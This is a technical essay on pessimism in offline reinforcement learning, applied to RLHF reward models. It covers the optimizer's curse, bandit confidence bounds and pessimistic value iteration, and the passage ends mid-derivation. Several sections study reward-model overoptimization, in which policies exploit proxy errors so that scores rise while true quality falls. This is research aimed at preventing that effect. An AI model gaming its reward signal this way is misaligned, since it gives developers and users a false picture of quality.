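# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in reward optimization for language models

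## Why an estimated reward should not simply be maximized

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their outcomes, without trying anything out first. Pessimism is a principle for choosing under those conditions, and researchers now also apply it to language models that learn from human ratings. It addresses a statistical problem that arises whenever someone estimates the value of several options from limited data and then picks the one with the highest estimate.

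An office manager inherits a spreadsheet of last year's lunch orders, which lists the day, the caterer and the staff's rating for each meal. She has to use it to write next year's standing order, which she cannot change once she has signed it. Each choice of caterer is an *action*, and the staff's enjoyment is the *reward*. Her standing order is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation (for example, noodles on most Mondays and pizza when there are visitors). The spreadsheet is her *offline data*, which she cannot add to. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the actions that a given policy would take. It is good for a policy that keeps ordering from a pizzeria with 100 rated lunches, but poor for one that switches to a noodle bar with a single rating.

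Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this setting with the usual online one, where the learner repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts. In one of their examples, many treatment histories are available, but clinicians would not let a partly trained policy treat patients. They explain that a policy can outperform the recorded behaviour only by departing from it. The learner therefore has to predict the results of actions that are rare or absent in the data, using a model fitted to common actions.

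### The winner's estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.54, so someone who picks that action expects about 1.54 on average and gets 0. Selecting the largest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias grows with the number of actions, to about 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

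*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect the name still used in decision analysis. With three equally good options and the same noise, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.85 on average. This overshoot shrinks slowly as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. At a separation of one unit, the overshoot is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.

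An inflated estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. In the example with ten equal actions, any choice is equally good, and the only consequence is that the reward is lower than estimated. If the errors are typically as large for one action as for another, and nothing else is known about them, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

Maximizing an estimated reward does harm when some options have much less data than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal points out that a charitable intervention can rank above a better one because its estimated effect is more uncertain. In the lunch example, suppose five caterers have 100 ratings each, so that the error in their averages has standard deviation 0.1, and five have one rating each, with an error of standard deviation 1. If all ten are equally good, the top estimate belongs to one of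 the once-rated caterers about 95% of the time. If those five are worse than the others by half a unit, one of them still comes first in almost four cases out of five. A manager who simply maximizes the estimate will then usually choose a worse lunch because she has so little data on it.

### How a language model learns from comparisons

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, usually abbreviated RLHF.

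Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first fine-tune this model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

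To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either one. A lead of one point raises the chance of preferring the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding five points to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is on an absolute scale.

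The *reward model* is a network trained on these comparisons to score a response to a prompt. It is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the formula above. The labels it learns from are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

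Policy training comes next. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current model, has the reward model score them, and raises the probability of the high-scoring ones in small, restricted steps. Developers do not let it chase the score alone. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

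where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the *reference policy*, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the old one did. The number $\tau$ sets the price of straying.

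*Best-of-n* sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without training the policy. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The resulting divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when $n$ is 1,000. If the reward model's scores for a prompt were pure noise, best-of-10 would be exactly the ten-action example.

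### Overoptimization

Scores that keep rising are therefore weak evidence that responses are getting better. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training or selection at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. It is hard to measure with people because each measurement of true quality would need a large batch of new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a model, and most later experiments copy their design.

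Gao and colleagues treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, or *gold reward*. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and measured the gold reward as optimization proceeded.

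The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that two short formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the effect that eventually reverses it. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Curve-fitting of this kind deserves some suspicion, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

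A single prompt from their experiments gives the flavour. The question is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 samples, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored almost four times as high and the gold model scored well below zero. (Among 30,000 samples the proxy's favourite was an answer about potholes, and the gold model liked that one even better than the sponge. Single prompts do not follow the average curve, and the gold model is only a stand-in for good judgement.)

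The selection effect with equal noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then each point of proxy gain brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward, equal to the share of the proxy's variance that is due to the gold reward. If half the variance is noise, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy, but more optimization never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline needs another cause, and they expect it to be mostly the shift away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They did not test this interpretation separately, but it matches the lunch example, where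 the harm came from options with little data.

The rise and fall does not occur with every faulty proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is off by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm however large $n$ becomes. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization selects. In practice they often do, even in settings quite unlike the original one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions in which the reward came from grading answers against written criteria instead of from a reward model fitted to comparisons. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, the proxy went on rising to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

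### What a bigger reward model or more data buys

Larger proxy reward models can be optimized further before the gold score starts to fall. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

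More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially, which suggests that the limit was the amount of information rather than the number of training steps. Above 2,000 comparisons the pattern was less regular, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for it.

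*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theory in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. The paper also repeats the earlier design with current open models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Half of the theoretical argument is about coverage. If rewards are independent across responses, the best estimate for a response that appears in no comparison is the average reward, so the policy can gain only by choosing among responses that the comparisons include. The expected maximum reward among those responses grows very slowly with their number. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

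In the experiments, the peak gold score followed this curve closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain $\log M$ fit nearly as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than the curve when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, since a straight line in $M$ reached only 0.571, but the evidence for the exact square root is weaker. How much divergence is worth allowing when training a model depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, and collecting more comparisons increases that amount only a little.

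The KL penalty does not remove the problem either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. The policy diverged less from the reference policy, but its gold score at a given divergence was no higher. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. But we should still expect the penalty to be imprecise, because it depends on how improbable a response is under the reference policy, regardless of how much information the comparisons provide about that response's reward.

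### Why this is an offline problem

In RLHF with PPO, the offline data are the annotators' comparisons. PPO generates new responses throughout training, as in online learning, but every score comes from a reward model fitted once to those comparisons. As long as that model stays fixed, more samples add no information about what people want. When the policy moves towards responses unlike those the annotators compared, it relies on reward estimates that little data supports.

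If developers periodically have people compare the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on these labels, the errors that the policy has begun to exploit show up in the data. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their PPO formula. Splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Even on this estimate, new labels only offset the $\beta$ term and do not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Collecting them also takes time and money, and the problem is offline again between rounds.

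Pessimism uses only the data already collected. It subtracts a penalty from each estimate, which is larger when less data supports the estimate, to get a lower bound that the true value very probably exceeds. It then chooses the action or policy with the highest lower bound, rather than the highest estimate.

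## Ranking single actions by a lower confidence bound

Online learning algorithms have long ranked actions by a bound instead of an estimate, but they use an upper bound. The standard setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and pulls one arm at a time to maximize the total payout. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, also mention a medical version, where each arm is a treatment and each pull is a patient. They measure a rule by its *regret*, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. They prove that for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. An action can look bad because of a few unlucky results, so a good rule has to keep trying it occasionally.

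The rule that Lai and Robbins propose usually takes the action with the highest average so far. It also checks the other actions in turn, and takes one of them instead if its *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true mean probably does not exceed, is at least as high as the leader's average. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simpler rule called UCB1. After $t$ choices, it takes the action with the highest value of

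$$\hat r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the action's average reward so far and $n(a)$ the number of times the player has tried it. The second term is a bonus for being little known.

This optimism works because taking an inferior action provides the data that corrects the mistake. Suppose UCB1 takes an action whose true mean is $\Delta$ below the best. Either one of the two averages is off by more than its bonus, which is rare, or the inferior action's bonus is still larger than $\Delta/2$. Each try shrinks that bonus, and after about $8\log t/\Delta^2$ tries it is too small to cause the mistake again. Auer and colleagues use this argument to show that regret is at most logarithmic in the number of choices, after any number of choices and not only in the long run.

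In offline learning, a mistaken choice does as much harm as it does online, but it yields no new data to learn from. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces offline learning with the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated reward, whereas the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus. The lack of new data is a reason to drop the bonus and choose the action with the highest estimate, but it doesn't explain why the rule should also subtract a penalty.

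### Computing the margin

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contain $n(a)$ independent rewards for action $a$, with average $\hat r(a)$ and true mean $r(a)$. Hoeffding's inequality, from which Auer and colleagues also derived their bonus, limits the chance that the average is too high by $b$ or more:

$$P\big(\hat r(a) \ge r(a) + b\big) \le e^{-2n(a)b^2}.$$

The bounds for all $k$ actions have to hold at once, because maximization tends to find the one action whose estimate went wrong. The chance that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total below $\delta$, we can allow each action a failure chance of $\delta/k$. Setting $e^{-2n(a)b^2} = \delta/k$ and solving for $b$ gives the margin

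$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{2n(a)}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean is then at least $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. Quadrupling the data halves the margin $b(a)$, while increasing the number of actions from 3 to 3,000 at $\delta = 0.1$ widens it by only 74%.

Suppose a larger office has ratings for three caterers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its manager sets $\delta = 0.1$.

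| Caterer | Ratings | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzeria | 400 | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.535 |
| Curry house | 100 | 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.510 |
| Noodle bar | 4 | 0.90 | 0.652 | 0.248 |

The LCB rule picks the pizzeria, whereas plain maximization picks the noodle bar. The rule also passes over the curry house, which has the higher average of the two well-known caterers, and a manager might reasonably find that too cautious. If the averages stayed the same, the curry house would need 154 ratings to overtake the pizzeria, and the noodle bar would need only 13. The choice of $\delta$ hardly matters here, since the pizzeria comes first for any value below about 0.83.

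The formula assumes that a caterer's ratings are independent, that its quality does not change, and that the number of ratings does not depend on their values. The last assumption is easy to violate. If last year's manager dropped any caterer after one bad lunch, the guarantee no longer follows directly.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it allows for ratings that are all either 0 or 1. If the ratings vary less, a margin based on their observed variance can be narrower. Auer and colleagues tried a variance-based bonus in the online problem. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

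### Only the comparator needs good data

The argument for subtracting the margin takes three inequalities. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound, and let $a$ be any other action we would like to compete with, the comparator. Suppose all the lower bounds hold, and suppose also that the comparator's average is not more than $b(a)$ below its true mean. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

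The first step holds because the chosen action's true mean is at least its lower bound. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound, and the third because the comparator's average is at most $b(a)$ below its true mean. The chosen action is therefore worse than the comparator by at most $2b(a)$. This bound fails with probability at most $\delta + \delta/k$, which is about 13% in the lunch example.

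In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues note that a 2020 theorem of Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare implies this inequality, which they suspect was already folklore. They also point out that it does not depend on the structure of the problem, so it holds for anything one can estimate with a valid margin, including whole policies.

The margin of the chosen action has dropped out of the result, and so have the margins of all the other actions. The same steps for the other two rules give a different answer:

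| Rule | Loss against comparator $a$ is at most | With the pizzeria as comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | $2b(a)$ | 0.13 |
| Highest average | $b(a) + b(\hat a)$ | 0.72 |
| Highest upper bound | $2b(\hat a)$ | 1.30 |

In the last two rows, $\hat a$ is the noodle bar, and the loss bound of 1.30 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain maximization often picks an action with little data, so to guarantee a small loss before seeing the results, we would need good data on every action that might look best. Online, the third row is the useful one because taking $\hat a$ reduces $b(\hat a)$.

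If the noodle bar is worth 0.90 and the pizzeria 0.60, the manager loses 0.30 on every lunch by choosing the pizzeria. The theorem allows this loss because its bound is twice the noodle bar's margin, or 1.30. Pessimism is only guaranteed to do about as well as actions that the data cover. But the manager can plan around the pizzeria's lower bound, since its true value is very probably at least 0.535, whereas an estimate picked for being the highest, like the noodle bar's 0.90, is usually too high.

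She can also compare her choice with what the office did last year. Averaging the inequality over last year's orders, with weights of 400, 100 and 4, limits the loss against that mixture to about 0.17. This limit holds with probability 80%, because it needs all three averages to be within their margins in both directions. Rarely used caterers have wide margins but little weight, so unbalanced data do not weaken the limit. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, treat this as a separate advantage of pessimism. A new policy usually replaces one already in use, and whoever introduces it has to be sure it is not worse.

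### Coverage as a single number

How much data the best action has depends on who collected the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express this with one *concentrability coefficient*. They suppose that an earlier policy took each of the $N$ recorded actions at random, choosing action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best action, $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

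$$\frac{1}{\mu(a^*)} \le C^*.$$

The numerator is 1 because the best policy always takes $a^*$. $C^*$ is 1 for data from an expert who always takes $a^*$, and $k$ for data spread evenly over $k$ actions. If we use the three caterers' observed shares as the probabilities, $C^*$ is 1.26 when the pizzeria is the best, about 5 when the curry house is, and 126 when the noodle bar is.

The best action appears about $N/C^*$ times in the data. Substituting this count into $2b(a^*)$ gives a suboptimality of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is what Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for the LCB rule. They also prove that no rule has a worst case of better order when $C^*$ is 2 or more. The LCB rule can be used without knowing $C^*$.

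Plain maximization can fail even when the data are nearly perfect. In the paper's example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Even if most of the data come from the best action, an inferior action may appear just once and happen to give 1, which makes its average the highest. For any $N \ge 500$, there is a problem in which the best action has more than 90% of the expected data and plain maximization still loses almost 0.3 on average. The LCB rule's loss on such problems shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

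When $C^*$ is below 2, though, a simpler rule has a much better guarantee. The best action then makes up more than half of the data on average, so one can ignore the rewards and choose the most frequent action. If the best action's share is 80%, the expected loss after 100 samples is below $10^{-9}$, whereas the LCB guarantee is of order 0.1, before constants and logarithms. This rule is a form of imitation, and it requires knowing from outside the data that the earlier decision-maker chose the best action most of the time. If the office bought mostly pizza because the pizzeria was next door, the number of pizza orders is no reason to choose pizza again.

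The LCB rule can also act as imitation learning if its margins are wide enough. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the penalties outweigh the averages, and the rule picks the action with the most data because its penalty is smallest. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of $\delta$ gives the best possible rate both below and above $C^* = 2$. Margins wide enough to match imitation on near-expert data are too wide for mixed data. I doubt this matters much in practice, because with two actions, a thousand samples and $\delta = 1/N$, the loss that their theorem proves unavoidable for LCB at $C^* = 1.5$ is smaller than $10^{-25}$.

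### More than one situation

Imitation loses its advantage once the right action depends on the situation. In a *contextual bandit* there are $S$ situations, such as ordinary days and days with visitors, each occurring with some frequency $\rho(s)$. The LCB rule then keeps a separate average and margin for every pair of situation and action, and takes the highest lower bound within each situation. The coefficient becomes the largest ratio over the situations,

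$$C^* = \max_s \frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^*(s))},$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in situation $s$. With two or more situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of the LCB rule is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

again apart from logarithms, and that no rule has a better worst case at any value of $C^*$. They call the rule *adaptively optimal*, since it achieves the best rate for whatever coverage the data have, without anyone telling it what that coverage is.

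The term $S/N$ comes from situations in which the best action never appears in the record, so no rule can be expected to find it. The factor $C^*-1$ comes from dividing the situations into two groups in the proof. In the first group, the best action appears at least ten times as often as all the others together. Its penalty is then so much smaller than theirs that the LCB rule almost always takes it, which amounts to imitation. The rule depends on comparing averages only in the second group, whose combined frequency is at most of order $C^*-1$. With near-expert data, the loss therefore falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

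Taking the most frequent action in each situation no longer works, even when $C^*$ is below 2. For $C^* = 1.2$, there is a problem on which this method loses at least 0.2 however much data it has. Last year's manager can have a good record overall but still have usually ordered the wrong thing on a fifth of the days, and imitation repeats that error.

Training a language model on human comparisons is also a contextual bandit problem, but hardly any prompt-response pair occurs twice in the data, so counts cannot provide a usable margin. The margin has to come from a model that relates the rewards of different responses to each other.

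### The challenge from worst-case analysis

Xiao and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They study rules that take the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and $\alpha = 0$ gives plain maximization. When the number of samples of each action is fixed, every rule has a worst-case loss of at least order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of samples of the action with the fewest. Every $\alpha$ between the usual LCB and UCB settings achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Pessimism, optimism and plain maximization are therefore equally good, up to that factor, by the usual standard of *minimax optimality*, which compares rules by their worst-case loss.

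The lunch example shows why. Suppose the noodle bar is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than the pizzeria. Its four ratings are barely enough to tell which. A pessimistic manager loses if the noodle bar is better, and an optimistic manager loses a similar amount if it is worse. A worst case taken over all problems includes both possibilities.

As Sentenac and colleagues explain, the two sets of results are compatible because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues hold $C^*$ fixed, which excludes problems where the best action appears in the data much less often than $C^*$ allows. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest samples. Whether pessimism has an advantage therefore depends on whether we can assume that the data cover a good action.

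The difference between the rules shows up on individual problems. Number the actions from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between action $i$ and the best. Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\min_i\left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_i}}\right) + \delta \quad\text{for LCB},$$

$$\min_i\left(\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_j}}\right) + \delta \quad\text{for UCB}.$$

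The LCB rule does well if at least one good action has plenty of data. The UCB rule does well if there is a good action such that every action worse than it has plenty of data, because a bad action with plenty of data won't look promising. Plain maximization needs both conditions. The UCB rule does better than the LCB rule when the data cover only bad actions. For example, if an office has tried only mediocre caterers and the good ones are untried, a pessimistic manager will pick the best of the mediocre ones, while an optimistic manager will order from a new caterer and get better food.

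That condition is harder to meet than the one for pessimism. Suppose $m$ of the $k$ actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one sample each. The LCB bound is then smaller than the UCB bound with probability at least $1 - 1/\binom{k}{m}$. This probability is at least one half when one of two actions has unlimited data, and at least 99.6% when five of ten do.

### Simulations with a hundred actions

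Upper bounds can mislead about actual performance, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. They used 100 actions with true means spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise of variance 1, and averaged each result over 500 runs. In one dataset, the best action had 30% of the samples and the other 99 shared the rest equally. In another, the tenth-best action had the 30%. The LCB rule did better than both UCB and plain maximization on both datasets. They then built one dataset in which only the best action was very rare, with one sample in 10,000, and another in which the ten best actions were very rare. UCB did best on both of these.

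Xiao and colleagues designed these four datasets to show that each rule has problems that suit it, so the results show only that. They also sampled problems at random. With two actions, LCB and UCB each came out ahead on half of the problems. With a random half or quarter of the actions well covered, the share of problems on which LCB was the best of the three rules quickly approached 1 as the number of actions grew.

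The simulation is decent evidence for pessimism as a default, but it assumes that an action's coverage is unrelated to its quality. If the data come from people who were trying to choose well, good actions are probably overrepresented, and pessimism should do even better. The simulation doesn't show how well pessimism works when something kept good actions out of the data, such as their price or a rule against them.

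### Looking for a better criterion

Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule does nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. Such rules do exist online, where they are judged against the logarithmic bound of Lai and Robbins. The proof uses two actions and a family of rules that slightly favour one or the other. Favouring an action raises the worst-case loss by no more than a constant factor, but makes errors exponentially rarer on problems where that action is better. Because no single rule can favour both actions, any rule's loss relative to the rule that favours the better action grows without limit on some problems as data accumulate.

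The theorem concerns ratios of losses, and the losses themselves are tiny. In the problems used for the proof, with 100 samples of the scarcer action, the neutral rule picks the wrong action less than once in three million runs, and the rule that leans the right way does so even less often. The theorem rules out a certain mathematical definition of the best rule, but the difference between these two rules is too small for a manager choosing between caterers to notice.

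To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues weight each problem by its difficulty, which they measure by how accurately one could estimate the best action's value from the data if told which action was best. They divide a rule's loss by this estimation error, so a large loss counts for less when the data on the best action are poor than when they are good. The LCB rule's worst ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of samples, and no rule can do much better. For UCB and plain maximization, there are sequences of datasets on which the ratio grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

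The criterion is close to circular, because the error in estimating the best action's value is essentially the comparator margin from the three-line proof. Xiao and colleagues themselves present the result as a characterization of pessimism, which helps when the data are informative about the best action's value. The criterion is still a reasonable standard for someone who cannot experiment. When the data contain almost no information about the best action, finding it is largely luck, so it makes sense to judge a rule mainly on the problems where the data could have helped.

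### When the choice is not final

The case for pessimism also weakens if the manager can revise her order. Sentenac and colleagues study learners who start with offline data and then make $T$ further choices, observing each result. When $T$ is 1, the problem is the offline one, and if every action but one has plenty of data, UCB picks the unknown action even when some of the known ones are good. When $T$ is large, trying unknown actions early is worthwhile because the results improve later choices, while LCB may never discover a good action that the old data missed. Which rule is better depends on how long the policy will be used, which the learner may not know. Their algorithm starts close to LCB and moves towards UCB over the rounds, and they prove that at any point it has done nearly as well as the better of the two.

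## Carrying the bound through a sequence of decisions

In many problems, an action affects the situation in which the next decision is made. An office's choice of caterer on Monday doesn't change what it can order on Tuesday, but a treatment changes the patient's condition, which the doctor then has to consider when choosing the next treatment. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, count this among the main difficulties of offline learning, because a small early departure from the best policy can grow over the following steps.

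The usual model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each of $H$ steps, the learner is in some *state* $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state $s'$. The chances of each reward and each new state depend only on the current step, state and action. A contextual bandit is an MDP with a single step.

The *value* of a state under a given policy is the total reward that the learner can expect from there to the end. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The *Bellman backup* computes this sum, averaged over what might happen:

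$$(\mathbb{B}V_{h+1})(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') \,\big|\, s,a\,\big].$$

Someone who knows the MDP can find the best policy by *value iteration*, which works backwards from the last step. At that step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, and that reward becomes the value of the state. At each earlier step, the best action is the one with the highest backup. An offline learner can imitate this procedure by replacing the expectation with an average over the recorded rewards and next states.

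### How an overestimate travels backwards

Suppose the office manager takes the staff out for lunch. She first turns left, towards a market hall, or right, towards the harbour, and then picks a food stall. The turn earns no reward. On earlier outings, groups took each turn 100 times. The highest-rated stall in the market hall averages 0.6 from 200 ratings (some groups arrived by another route). The highest-rated stall at the harbour averages 1.0 from only two ratings, because nearly everyone who went there ate elsewhere. Assume the other stalls are too poor to matter.

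Plain value iteration gives the harbour a value of 1.0 and the market hall a value of 0.6, so its policy turns right. The 100 recorded right turns show only that turning right leads to the harbour, so the choice is less well supported than it looks. They contain no information about the stall, and the error from its two ratings passes unchanged into the value of the turn.

Such errors add up over multiple steps. Suppose every step offers ten equally good actions that lead to the same next state, and each estimated reward has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1. Choosing the action with the highest estimate inflates the value by about 0.15 at each step. A ten-step plan then looks about 1.5 points better than it is.

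### Subtracting a penalty at every backup

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, correct this with *pessimistic value iteration*. It also works backwards from the last step, but it subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated backup before choosing an action:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{B}}$ is the backup estimated from the data. The algorithm clips the result to the range of possible total rewards, picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, and uses that action's $\hat Q_h$ as the state's value $\hat V_h$ when it computes the previous step.

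The penalty has to be an *uncertainty quantifier*. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}\hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for every step, state and action at once. Both sides of the difference use the same estimated next-step value $\hat V_{h+1}$, so each penalty only has to cover the error of one backup. The penalties at later steps have already dealt with the errors in $\hat V_{h+1}$ itself.

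For the lunch outing, take a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the data.

| Turn | Average at best stall | Penalty at the stall | Value of the place | Penalty for the turn | Value of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The manager now turns left. Both turns carry the same penalty because both have 100 records, so the difference comes entirely from the stalls.

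### Which part of the loss the penalty removes

To explain why this works in general, Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality of a learned policy into three parts. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$ minus the learner's estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, so that it is positive when the estimate is too low. Write $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the best one. The suboptimality is then exactly

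$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

The subscript on each expectation names the policy whose path the errors are averaged along.

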